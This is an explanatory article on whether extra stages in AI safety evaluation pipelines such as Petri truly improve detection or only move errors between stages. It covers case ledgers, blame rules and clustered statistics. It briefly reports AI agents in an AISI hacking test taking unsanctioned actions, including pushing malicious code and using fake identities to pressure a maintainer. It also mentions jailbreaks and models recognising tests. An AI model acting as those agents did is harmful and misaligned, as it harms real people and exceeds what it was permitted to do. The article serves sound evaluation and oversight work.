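# Whether multi-stage evaluation gains reflect real improvement or relocated errors

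## How an evaluation can report more failures without getting better

A staged safety evaluation tests an AI model in several stages. Each stage passes cases on, flags them, discards them or changes them. A case is normally one run of the model on one scenario, which the evaluation checks for a particular kind of bad conduct, such as lying to a user or helping with a violent plan. The evaluation ends with a list of flagged cases, and the number of cases on that list can become the published result.

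Teams extend evaluation pipelines with second judges, further questions, repeated runs and checks on flagged cases. If the headline number of reported failures rises after such a change, it could mean that the pipeline has become better at finding failures, or that it makes as many mistakes as before but where nobody counts them.

### Petri, stage by stage

Petri is an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to check each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5 for tendencies like deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of whether models sabotage AI research. The nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops it.

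An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short, plain-language description of the scenario. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* offers more than 170 ready-made seeds. In one, an AI model called the auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode to see whether the tested model will support the user's destructive plans. The auditor writes the tested model's standing instructions, invents any tools the scenario needs, fakes their results and sends the first message. In the worked example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, the user has been awake for two days and wants help emptying a savings account and driving to Nevada. If the tested model urges caution, the auditor can rewind the conversation and ask for something milder, like ideas for a spontaneous road trip. The tested model does not remember the abandoned branch.

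Another model, the judge, then reads the whole transcript, including abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on as many as 38 dimensions, citing messages as evidence. Someone must then choose the score at which a transcript is flagged. The whistleblowing study in the tool's original technical report, Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), counted only transcripts that scored 9 or 10. A cut-off of 7 could have produced more flags from the same transcripts, without any change in the models.

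People then read the transcripts, but they can't read them all. In the 2025 pilot, each of the 14 tested models produced 555 transcripts, and one transcript often runs to tens of thousands of tokens (word fragments). So readers start with the transcripts that the judge scored worst, and they may never see a failure that the judge scored as less serious. Anthropic warns that the judge "may miss subtle forms of misalignment while flagging benign behaviors", and recommends also reading a representative sample.

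### Why teams add stages

Judges err in both directions, and the remedy depends on the direction.

A follow-up stage re-examines the cases that an earlier stage let pass. For instance, a second judge might reread every transcript with a low score. The validation figures in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) show why a team would want such a stage. An automated setup of three evaluators looked for jailbreaks, which are responses in which a model gives dangerous help despite its safeguards. Its verdicts matched human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples, but it missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. Agreement was still high because the setup classified nearly all the harmless responses correctly. Its false positive rate was 4.6% for one model and below 3.0% for every other.

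A confirmation stage re-examines flagged cases and drops those it judges to be false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of the safety of AI agents that store memories of past tasks, shows why such a stage can help. A human annotator audited 1,710 verdicts by its judge model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, which is now old. The judge found 95% to 100% of the true violations, depending on the kind of verdict, but only 50% to 69% of its flags were correct. On responses that drew on stored memories, it raised 112 false alarms and missed 2 violations, so a follow-up stage looking for missed violations would have found almost nothing. The paper sensibly treats the resulting violation rate as an upper bound.

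A retry is a repeated run or a repeated judgement of the same case. Some retries only recover from crashes. The software underneath Petri can automatically rerun tasks that end in unexpected errors, according to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*. Other retries address random variation. A tested model may lie in one run and tell the truth in the next, and a judge may give the same transcript different scores. When Anthropic had one judge score the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect consistency. Petri can therefore run each scenario several times, and by default it averages the scores. Users can also set it to keep the highest score, in which case one bad score in five is enough for a flag.

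### Four ways to count errors

This only helps if someone can tell which flags are right, and that requires a reference check. A reference check is the best available way to determine whether a case is a true failure, and is usually a careful human review. A true failure is a case in which the tested model did what the evaluation is meant to detect, whether or not any stage flagged it. All other cases are clean.

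*RealSec-bench* (2026), which tests how secure the code is that language models write, contains a small confirmation stage with real numbers. An ordinary code scanner raised alerts about possible vulnerabilities, and people reviewed 89 of them by hand. A panel of model "voters" then judged the alerts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Still flagged after the vote | Dropped by the vote | Total |
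|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real vulnerability (true failure) | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| No vulnerability (clean case) | 20 | 29 | 49 |
| Total | 54 | 35 | 89 |

- The detection rate (also sensitivity or recall) is the share of true failures that carry a flag at the end of the pipeline. Here it is 34 of 40, or 85%.
- A miss is a true failure without a flag at the end, whichever stage lost it. The vote produced six.
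- The false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases that carry a flag at the end: 20 of 49, or 41%. It looks alarming because every clean case in the table had already fooled the scanner.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true failures: 34 of 54, or 63%, up from 45% before the vote.

The table omits vulnerabilities on which the scanner raised no alert. The detection rate of scanner and vote together is therefore at most 85%, and the table doesn't show how far below that it is. Precision has a different weakness because it depends on the tested model as well as the pipeline. If a new model fails half as often, precision falls even when the detection rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

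### 83% more failures?

In an invented example, a team collects 1,000 runs of a model, and its pipeline flags 78 of them. The team then adds a follow-up stage that rechecks the runs that passed, and the number of flagged runs rises to 143. The team announces that its evaluation now catches 83% more failures.

The division is correct. But the team counted flags, and flags come from two sources:

flags = (detection rate × true failures) + (false-alarm rate × clean cases)

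Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same relation for judges that mark answers as correct, and they warn that a reported improvement may reflect the judge's errors rather than a better model. In the invented example, the 65 extra flags could all be true failures that the old pipeline missed, all be clean runs, or be any mixture of the two. If, say, 900 of the 1,000 runs are clean, a rise of only about seven percentage points in the false-alarm rate would produce 65 new flags without catching any new failures. If a confirmation stage follows, 143 is an intermediate count, and the final list may be no longer than the old one.

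Real pipelines show the same spread. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, had two AI scanners search transcripts for flaws in the tests themselves, and compared the flags with human grades. The scanners were looking for faulty benchmarks rather than misbehaving models, but the error rates work in the same way. One flaw was that the tested model could find the solution and skip the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone detected 42% of such cases, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When a flag from either Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 counted, detection rose to 75%, but the false-alarm rate quadrupled to 20%. A rule that gave more weight to agreement between the two lowered the figures to 39% and 4%. The F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision in a single number, barely changed, at 0.50 for Sonnet 4.6 alone and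 0.49 under both combined rules.

For tasks that a model could pass by guessing, adding the second scanner made the results worse. GPT-5.4 alone had a detection rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 14%. Adding Sonnet 4.6's flags raised the false-alarm rate to 17% without changing the detection rate, though people had checked only 79 transcripts for this flaw, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Where the required answer format was unclear, the pair had a detection rate of 61%, compared with 25% and 45% for the individual scanners, and a slightly higher F1 score than either, though the error range on the 61% is wide, from 40% to 89%. The same two scanners under the same rule gave three different results, and the number of flags would have risen each time.

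False alarms can also reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack method with the highest raw success rate came last after a correction for the judge's precision.

### Improvement, trade and relocated error

An added stage really improves the pipeline if the final results have fewer misses without more false alarms, or fewer false alarms without more misses. Results with and without the stage have to be compared on the same cases, using the same reference check.

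Each condition rules out a way the count could rise without the evaluation improving. The count has to come from the end of the pipeline because a later stage may discard what an earlier one found. The cases have to be the same because a new batch may contain more failures, or more obvious ones. And if the reviewers loosen their definition of a failure, false alarms get counted as true failures even though the flags are the same. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* similarly advises Petri users to keep the judge's scoring rules stable and, if the rules must change, to rerun every side of the comparison.

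When a change lowers one kind of error but raises the other, whether it is worthwhile depends on how harmful each error is. The vote in *RealSec-bench* removed 29 false alarms but lost 6 real vulnerabilities, so it helps overall only if a missed vulnerability is less than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. That may be a good trade for a team with one reviewer and thousands of alerts, but a developer checking before release whether a model sabotages its own oversight would probably reject it.

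The benchmark's designers then added a final judge that weighs the voters' reasoning. They report a detection rate of 98.0% and a precision of 81.7%, a real improvement over the vote alone on both kinds of error. Compared with the raw scanner, whose alerts by definition include all 40 real vulnerabilities, the judge misses one vulnerability in exchange for far fewer false alarms. The reported figures are slightly inconsistent, however. A 98% detection rate means 39 of the 40 vulnerabilities, and the reported 77.6% cut in false alarms leaves 11 of the original 49. That gives a precision of 39 out of 50, or 78%. The judge improves on the vote at either precision, but the discrepancy shows up only when the percentages are converted back to counts.

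A relocated error disappears from one stage's figures and reappears in another stage, as another type of error or in a group that nobody counts. This usually happens in one of four ways. First, a follow-up stage can recover missed failures by flagging more of everything, which replaces misses with false alarms. Second, a later stage can discard a true failure that the follow-up stage found, so the failure counts as a catch in one stage's figures and a miss at the end. Third, runs can drop out of the score. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) filter out empty and incomplete runs before starting their analysis, and Meridian Labs tells users to drop or rerun failed audits. Both habits are reasonable, but a true failure in a dropped run is no longer counted. Fourth, a stage can swap one type of failure for another. The realism measures in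 Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced the number of runs in which models recognised the test, but some models then overlooked the temptation built into it.

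## Tracking every case through every stage

A case ledger is a table that records every case from entry to final verdict, so that the counts at each stage add up. A spreadsheet is enough, and the hard part is keeping track of cases that drop out before the final verdict.

### Building the ledger

The team first decides what counts as a case. Each case gets one row in the ledger, so a scenario that runs five times normally gets five rows. A Petri transcript gets one row, however many abandoned branches it contains. Each row needs an identifier before the first stage begins, because if the team creates identifiers only when it saves a verdict, a run that crashes earlier never enters the ledger.

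Next, the team lists every way in which a case can leave each stage:

- Flagged: the stage reports a failure.
- Passed: the stage finds no failure.
- Discarded: the stage removes the case, for instance because a confirmation stage drops the flag or a filter throws out a very short run. The ledger should give the reason, since a dropped flag reflects a judgement about the model's conduct and a length filter doesn't.
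- Errored: the stage crashes or times out before it reaches a verdict.
- Unparseable: the stage produces an answer, but the software can't read a verdict from it.

The number of cases entering each stage must equal the number leaving it. If 922 runs enter a second judge and it returns 915 verdicts, someone has to find the other seven. They are easy to miss. For example, a script that searches the judge's answer for the word "unsafe" will count a blank answer as a pass, so the totals will match even though seven runs never received a verdict. Errored and unparseable cases therefore need their own columns, even if the team expects those columns to stay empty.

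The last column holds the result of the reference check: true failure, clean or unknown. Most rows in a real ledger will stay unknown because careful human review is expensive. "Estimating what the pipeline missed" explains how to work from a sample.

### The invented example in full

In the invented example, the team's 1,000 runs contain 100 true failures and 900 clean runs. The old pipeline flags 60 of the failures and 18 of the clean runs. The new pipeline keeps the old judge as its first stage and adds two more. A follow-up stage rechecks the 922 runs that the first judge passed, and a confirmation stage then re-examines every run that either stage flagged. No run crashes and every verdict is readable.

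| | True failures | Clean runs | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Enter the first judge** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Passed | 40 | 882 | 922 |
| **Enter the follow-up stage** | 40 | 882 | 922 |
| Flagged | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Passed | 20 | 837 | 857 |
| **Enter the confirmation stage** | 80 | 63 | 143 |
| Flag kept | 65 | 13 | 78 |
| Flag dropped | 15 | 50 | 65 |

The new pipeline ends with 65 detections and 13 false alarms. The team could correctly report that its follow-up stage found 20 more failures and its confirmation stage removed 79% of false alarms. From those two statements, a reader who knew the old results would probably expect 80 detections and about four false alarms (79% fewer than the old 18).

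The gap arises because each added stage partly undoes the other's work. The follow-up stage finds 20 failures, and the confirmation stage drops 15, for a net gain of 5. The follow-up stage also adds 45 false alarms, bringing the total to 63, and the confirmation stage removes 50, leaving 13, only 5 fewer than before the two stages. Of the 35 remaining misses, 20 got past both judges. The other 15 are now missed at the confirmation stage, so a report on the follow-up stage alone would still count them as catches.

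This is still an improvement by the standard of the previous section, because misses and false alarms both fell. The improvement is small, and "Comparing the old pipeline with the new one" covers whether five detections in 100 could be luck. The number of flags alone would not show the improvement, because the final list contains 78 runs, the same as the old one.

The totals also leave something open. Anywhere from none to all of the 15 dropped failures could be ones that the old pipeline used to catch. At one extreme the new list contains all 60 old catches and 5 new ones, and at the other it contains 45 old catches and 20 new ones. A team that had lost 15 old catches would want to read them before switching, in case they included the most serious failures. That is why the ledger has to keep one row per case. (In this pipeline the follow-up stage receives only runs that the first judge passed,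 so the two can't flag the same failure. Where stages overlap, the rules in "Counting each failure once" apply.)

### Rates within a stage and rates over all cases

In the example, the follow-up stage detects 20 of the 40 true failures that reach it, a conditional rate of 50%. Since there are 100 true failures in total, it adds 20 percentage points to the overall detection rate, before the confirmation stage removes some of these detections. Developers of a single stage tend to quote conditional rates, which are useful for repairing that stage, but someone deciding whether to trust the evaluation needs the overall rate.

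Conditional rates combine into overall ones by multiplication. In this pipeline,

final detection rate = (share flagged by the first judge + share passed by the first judge × follow-up detection rate) × share of true failures that the confirmation stage keeps

which gives (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.50) × 0.8125 = 0.65. The same calculation for clean runs gives (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.051) × 0.206, or a final false-alarm rate of 1.4%, down from 2.0%.

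The formula also implies that the new pipeline beats the old detection rate of 60% only if the confirmation stage keeps more than 75% of the true failures that reach it (60 of 80). It keeps 81%. If it kept 70%, the new pipeline would detect only 56 failures, fewer than the old one, even though the follow-up stage would still have found the same 20.

A stage's conditional rate depends on which cases the earlier stages let through, so it can't be assumed to hold in another pipeline. The 40 failures that reach the follow-up stage are ones the first judge missed. On an ordinary mix of failures, the same stage might find far more than half. If the team improves the first judge so that it misses only the 20 most subtle failures, the follow-up stage's detection rate may fall sharply even though the stage itself hasn't changed.

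### A ledger with 720 rows

Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, tracked every case through a pipeline that cases left at almost every possible point. The pipeline used one language model, GLM-5.2, in three roles. The first call made a decision on a consumer complaint about a financial company, the second audited the decision, and the third, the escalation stage, tried to repair any problem. Rahman took 60 complaints and prepared four versions of the evidence for each: intact, condensed so that details were lost, with parts missing, and with contradictions added. This produced 240 sequences of three calls, or 720 calls in total.

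All 720 calls appear in the ledger, but seven have no stored result because of timeouts or address errors. Of the 720, only 470 produced output in the format that the software required. The sequences ended as follows:

| | Intact | Condensed | Parts missing | Contradictory | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unreadable output in at least one stage | 40 | 29 | 46 | 28 | 143 |
| Damage detected but not repaired | 0 | 29 | 14 | 28 | 71 |
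| False assurance from the audit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| At least one result missing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Success | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |

Overall, 93% of sequences failed. Even when the evidence was intact, 72% failed, nearly all because at least one output was unreadable. Rahman rightly warns against attributing the 93% failure rate to the damaged evidence.

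The rates look far better when they count only the outputs that the software could read. The audit detected the damage in 100% of the 141 readable outputs, but it delivered a usable warning in only 78% of the 180 sequences with damaged evidence. Since the 100% covers only damaged evidence, an audit that always reported damage would have scored just as well. With intact evidence, the escalation stage succeeded in all 25 readable outputs, but there were 60 cases overall, and only 17 of them got through all three stages.

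Errors also moved between categories. At the decision stage, the share of readable outputs rose from 51% with intact evidence to 85% with condensed evidence, but the number of fully successful sequences fell from 17 to zero. A team that monitored only format errors would have concluded that condensing the evidence helped.

The table gives each sequence only one label, so it hides cases where a sequence had more than one problem. Six audit outputs gave false assurance, but only three sequences carry that label, because some of the sequences containing those outputs probably also had an unreadable output elsewhere. A ledger that records each problem in its own column keeps this overlap, and the team can still derive a single label later.

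The ledger also has no reference column to check the verdicts against. The model filled in the field that decided whether a stage had succeeded, and no person checked it. A stage counted as successful only if the model judged the case valid, so correctly reporting too little evidence would have counted as a failure. The zeros for damaged evidence may therefore include some sensible refusals to decide. The accounting of where cases went is exemplary, but it doesn't show how many verdicts were right.

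### How every stage can improve while the total stays the same

Suppose a pipeline sends easy cases to a cheap judge and hard cases to an expensive one. The cheap judge gets three cases, with error probabilities of 10%, 10% and 30%. The expensive judge gets two, each with an error probability of 50%. The team then reroutes the 30% case to the expensive judge, which also has a 30% chance of getting it wrong.

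| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cheap judge, average chance of error | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Expensive judge, average chance of error | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| All five cases | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Both judges now have better figures, but the pipeline makes the same number of errors as before. This happens whenever a case moves from a group where it is worse than average to one where it is better than average. Statisticians call it the Will Rogers effect, after a joke attributed to the American humorist that the Okies who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence in both states.

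*The Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, 1985), the study that gave the effect its name, compared lung cancer patients first treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. Doctors sort lung cancers into stages by how far the disease has spread, and six-month survival had risen in all three stages. But the 1977 patients had been through new kinds of scans, which revealed small secondary tumours that doctors would once have missed. Patients with these tumours were now placed in a more advanced stage. They were sicker than the others in the stage they left and healthier than the others in the stage they joined, so survival improved in both without any patient living longer. When the study grouped patients by symptoms, which the new scans could not change, the 1977 patients and the earlier ones had similar survival rates.

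A later study by Feinstein's group isolated the effect by classifying the same patients twice, once with the old diagnostic data and once with all the new data. *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading* (Testa, Nahum and colleagues, 1999) reports that the new data moved 15% of the patients from the first two stages into the third. Six-month survival rose from 83% to 89% in the first stage, from 61% to 62% in the second and from 39% to 44% in the third. With a finer system of five stages, 25% of patients moved. Splitting an evaluation pipeline into more stages likewise creates more boundaries for cases to cross.

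The remedy is to report the result for all cases together. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?*, a recent article on lung surgery, notes that the effect can distort comparisons of survival by stage but not comparisons of a whole group of patients. Yet in the 1985 study, survival also rose in the whole group, which migration between stages can't explain. The later patients were diagnosed earlier in the course of the disease, so their survival was measured from an earlier point. Totals are comparable only if cases enter the count at the same point. In an evaluation, the equivalent mistake would be to give runs an identifier at launch in the old pipeline but only after a successful finish in the new one.

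### When a changed answer is still wrong

Some stages change answers instead of flagging cases. The ledger for such a stage needs one column for the answer before the stage and another for the answer after it. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) shows what goes wrong when the two columns are merged.

In one study, language models answered maths and science questions and could then revise their answers. In the debate version, three copies of a model read one another's answers and could revise their own over several rounds. In the self-correction version, a single copy reviewed its own answer. In each of 14 combinations of model, question set and method, between 53% and 94% of the revised answers were wrong.

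That sounds like a strong case against second stages, and Nilayam and colleagues treat it as one. They argue that extra rounds can't improve accuracy as long as most revisions end wrong. But many of the revised answers had been wrong to begin with, and replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Only two kinds of change count:

change in accuracy = (wrong-to-right changes − right-to-wrong changes) ÷ number of answers

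The paper's own data contain a counterexample. When GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 84% of its revisions ended wrong, yet its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. The paper suggests that majority voting among the three copies of the model might explain the gain, but the corrections are enough to explain it. With 60 problems, three copies and three repeats, each round has 540 answers. The gain is a net 46 answers, and 68 of the 431 revisions ended right. The accuracy figure also probably doesn't involve voting, because 45.19% corresponds to 244 of 540 individual answers, while no whole number out of 180 majority votes gives that percentage.

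The opposite cohort is harder to explain. When Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from Meta, debated school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, its accuracy fell from 42% to 33%. The paper attributes the drop to the high share of revisions that ended wrong (94%), but this is inconsistent with its statement that changes to a right answer make up less than 2% of revisions across the cohorts.

The paper doesn't state how many GSM8K questions this model answered, but the number can be estimated from its revisions. The model made 426 revisions, at a rate of 11.89%, so it had about 3,580 opportunities to revise. That is consistent with 100 questions, three copies, three repeats and four rounds of revision. Each round would then have 900 answers, and a fall of nine points would be a net loss of 81 correct answers.

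| Change | If under 2% of revisions broke a right answer | What the fall to 33% requires |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong to right | 27 | 27 |
| Right to wrong | at most 8 | 108 |
| Wrong to another wrong answer | at least 391 | 291 |
| Net change in right answers | at least +19 | −81 |
| Change in accuracy | about +2 points | −9 points |

By the paper's account, accuracy should have risen slightly, but it fell by nine points. For that to happen, about 25% of the revisions must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper leaves unreadable answers out of its revision counts, but they can't explain the discrepancy because only about 17 of 3,600 opportunities are missing.

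The self-correction results have the same problem. The same small model lost ten points when it reviewed its own work, probably 30 of 300 answers. But 2% of its 159 revisions is three, so even if none of the other revisions had helped, the loss would have been one point.

So right-to-wrong changes were almost certainly much more common in these cohorts than the paper states. The paper's scoring rule probably helped hide this, because it puts every revision that ends wrong into one category, whether the original answer was right or wrong. A stage that only swaps wrong answers for other wrong answers wastes money, but if a quarter of its changes make right answers wrong, it should be switched off or allowed to change an answer only on strong evidence.

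In another cohort, revision counts that left out unreadable answers didn't account for much of the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 5.4 points in debates on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. With nine answers per question, that is about 97 more right answers, but only 54 revisions ended in a right answer, so at least 43 must have come from outside the revision counts. Most likely the software couldn't read some of the early answers but could read the later ones, in which case part of the apparent gain came from better formatting.

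The range of 53% to 94% doesn't apply to a judge that can only flag a case or pass it. With two possible verdicts, changing a wrong verdict always makes it right. If more than half of such a judge's changes produced wrong verdicts, the pipeline's accuracy would fall.

### Which stage is to blame?

Once a ledger shows 35 misses, the team will want to know which stage to repair. The confirmation stage is fairly clearly responsible for the 15 true failures it dropped. The 20 that both judges missed are harder to assign, and published rules for assigning blame give different results for them.

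Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied pipelines in which one model plans an answer, a second works it out and a third criticises it. His ledger records whether each later stage repaired a wrong answer or harmed a right one, and it attributes every final error to the earliest stage whose mistake no later stage repaired. An item that is wrong at all three stages therefore counts against the planner alone, although the other two models had a chance to fix it. *LongRCA Bench* (2026), which tests methods for finding the cause of failures in long agent runs, uses a similar convention. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead blames the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the blame using Shapley values, which average the difference each step makes across all combinations of the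 other steps, so two equally responsible steps get half each.

Applied to the invented example, the three rules produce these charges:

| Rule | First judge | Follow-up stage | Confirmation stage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Earliest unrepaired mistake | 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Point at which the miss became inevitable | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| Shared blame | 10 | 10 | 15 |

The follow-up stage is responsible for 20 misses, 10 or none, depending on the rule, and all three counts are valid. The earliest-mistake rule suits a team that wants to know where errors begin, and the inevitability rule suits one that wants to know where it had its last chance to stop them. But a team that changes the rule between two reports can make a stage look better without changing it, so the rule should stay the same and each report should name it.

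Fixing a stage also may not recover every failure blamed on it. If the team fixed the first judge so that it flagged all 20 of these failures, only about 16 would pass the confirmation stage at its present rate of 81%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step in a failed run as one whose correction would have prevented the failure, and notes that several steps in the same run can qualify. A run may also have no decisive step, if two stages would each have lost the case on their own.

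Sometimes accuracy is lost in the handover between stages. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) found that splitting a task across several model calls reduced accuracy by up to 40.5 percentage points, mainly because later calls no longer had the original problem. The fix was to include the original problem in the later calls. A confirmation judge that receives a two-line summary of a transcript could reject real failures for the same reason, in which case a stronger judge would help little.

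Finding the responsible step in a real log is difficult even with an agreed rule. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 test on failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents passed work to one another. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2%. *AgentEval* (2026), a more recent system, still got 28% of attributions wrong, and 41% of those errors occurred where independent failures met at a single step. Most evaluation pipelines have only a few stages, which makes the task easier, but independent failures can meet there too. For example, a judge may receive an incomplete transcript and also misapply its scoring rules.

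Teams can test an explanation by replaying stored cases with one stage changed. This is easier for an evaluation than for a live agent because the transcripts already exist. But the later stages still behave randomly. *Causal Agent Replay* points out that rerunning one step also reruns every step after it, so a harmless early step can seem to matter just because a later step came out differently. Comparing several replays with the stage changed to several with nothing changed gives a fairer estimate of the stage's effect, though that estimate still includes how later stages respond to the new result.

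If replaying a case doesn't show what caused the error, the ledger should mark the cause as unresolved. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents from their own failures, has a label for cases with several causes or an unknown one, so that it doesn't train the model to work around a broken tool or a badly calibrated judge.

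## Counting each failure once

A ledger with one row per case makes the totals from each stage add up, but the team still has to decide what counts as one failure. The same evidence can produce very different headline numbers depending on that choice.

| What gets counted more than once | Rule |
|---|---|
| Two stages flag the same run | Match flags by run identifier and count the run once |
| One run contains several bad actions | Count the run once in the failure rate and report the actions separately |
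| Several judges score one transcript | Combine their scores into one result per transcript, by a rule fixed in advance |
| One defect causes failures in many runs | Count every failing run in the failure rate, but list the defect once |

### Actions and runs

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents in one of its tests had targeted real people and organisations. The agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. They had internet access, and the developers' misuse filters were turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.

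Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, across nine runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models | All |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 | 122 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 | 19 |
| Runs with at least one | 9 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Share of runs affected | 20.9% | 2.9% | 0% | 8.2% |
| Actions per 100 runs | 39.5 | 5.7 | 0 | 15.6 |

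Dividing the 19 failed actions by the 122 runs gives 15.6%, nearly double the true share of runs that went wrong, which is 8.2%. A team that switched from counting runs to counting actions could likewise report 90% more failures without having found anything new. The 8.2% also depends on this particular mix of models. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5 and failed at its rate, about 26 would have been affected.

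Counting actions is right when each one adds harm. Every message to a real person can deceive another victim, and leaking a thousand medical records does more damage than leaking one. Counting actions also makes sense when testing a monitor that has to block them one at a time. But the team then has to define an action. If an agent creates three fake identities to support one request, that could count as one action or three.

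Action counts can also be very large for uninteresting reasons. In a 2025 study of its own hacking tests, AISI found that one model had called the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. In roughly 30% of its attempts, nearly all its messages were refusals, which it typically sent through that tool. The number of calls mostly reflects how long the software kept prompting a model that had refused, so the share of attempts is a better measure of how much of the test was spoiled. AISI suggests recording both how many transcripts contain a feature and how common it is within each.

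### When two stages find the same failure

Unlike the pipeline in the running example, some pipelines send every case to both stages, so the two can find the same failure. In a separate invented example, stage A finds 60 true failures, stage B finds 50, and 35 of those are the same runs. The sum is 110, but it includes 35 failures twice. The distinct total is

60 + 50 − 35 = 75

Stage A alone found 25 of these failures, stage B alone found 15, and both found the other 35. Each stage's credit depends on how those 35 are counted.

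| | Stage A | Stage B | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Each stage alone | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Credit if A comes first | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Credit if B comes first | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Added when the other is present | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Average over both orders | 42.5 | 32.5 | 75 |

Both stages check every case, so their order affects only which one is credited with the failures they both detect. A team that added B to an existing A would report 15 new failures from B, while a team that started with B and added A would credit B with 50.

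The team should decide whether to keep B based on the 15 failures it would miss without B. If B costs $3,000 per evaluation, each of those failures costs $200 to find. Dividing by all 50 failures that B catches gives $60, which understates the cost because the team would still catch 35 of them without B. The figures for each stage alone are useful if the budget covers only one stage, or if the team wants to know what it would still catch if the other stage broke down.

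The average over both orders is the Shapley value, which the previous section used to divide blame. It splits the shared failures equally, so A gets 25 + 17.5 = 42.5 and B gets 15 + 17.5 = 32.5. This is a fair way to share credit between two groups of developers, but a poor way to decide whether to remove a stage, because removing B loses 15 failures, not 32.5.

The figure for what each stage adds holds only while the other stages stay in place. If A and B had found the same 60 failures, each would add nothing while the other was present, and a team that dropped both as useless would miss all 60. The team has to recalculate the figures after each removal.

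False alarms overlap too, so clean runs need the same table. The 15 extra failures B catches might come with five extra false alarms or with 150. The overlap between the stages can also help estimate how many failures both missed, as discussed in "Estimating what the pipeline missed".

### Why 1,086 scores are not 1,086 observations

For the release of Petri 2.0 in January 2026, Anthropic tested each model on 181 scenarios. Two auditor models each ran every scenario once, producing 362 transcripts per tested model. Three judge models scored every transcript, which gave each tested model 1,086 scores on each dimension. Anthropic published average scores with 95% confidence intervals but didn't state how it grouped the scores when calculating the intervals.

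The grouping matters because the six scores for a scenario are related. A scenario that strongly tempts the model will probably produce bad conduct with either auditor, and all three judges read the same transcript. *Audit tools of the trade*, a 2026 study that also had three judges score each Petri-style transcript, found correlations of 0.60 to 0.92 between pairs of judges on the scores for bad conduct. A third judge can reduce noise in a transcript's score, but it adds no evidence about what the model would do in a 182nd scenario.

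Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to evaluations:

design effect = 1 + (scores per group − 1) × correlation within a group

Dividing the number of scores by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent scores. With six scores per scenario, 1,086 scores are equivalent to 1,086 independent ones if scores within a scenario are uncorrelated, and to 181 if they are perfectly correlated. At a hypothetical correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 4, so the scores are equivalent to about 272 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval is twice as wide as one that ignores the grouping.

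The team doesn't need to know the correlation to get this right. It can average the six scores for each scenario and calculate the uncertainty from the 181 averages:

standard error = standard deviation of the scenario averages ÷ √181

The 95% confidence interval is then the overall average plus or minus about two standard errors. If some scores are missing, the groups have different sizes, and the team can use a cluster bootstrap instead. The team draws 181 scenarios at random, allowing repeats, and averages all the scores for the scenarios drawn. It repeats this thousands of times, and the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, resamples whole groups this way.

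*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much the grouping matters in ordinary benchmarks. MGSM asks the same 250 maths questions in several languages, for a total of 2,500. Grouping the translations of each question made the standard error 1.88 times as large, so the 2,500 answers gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Miller recommends publishing the number of groups beside the number of questions. For Petri 2.0, that would mean reporting 181 scenarios next to the 1,086 scores.

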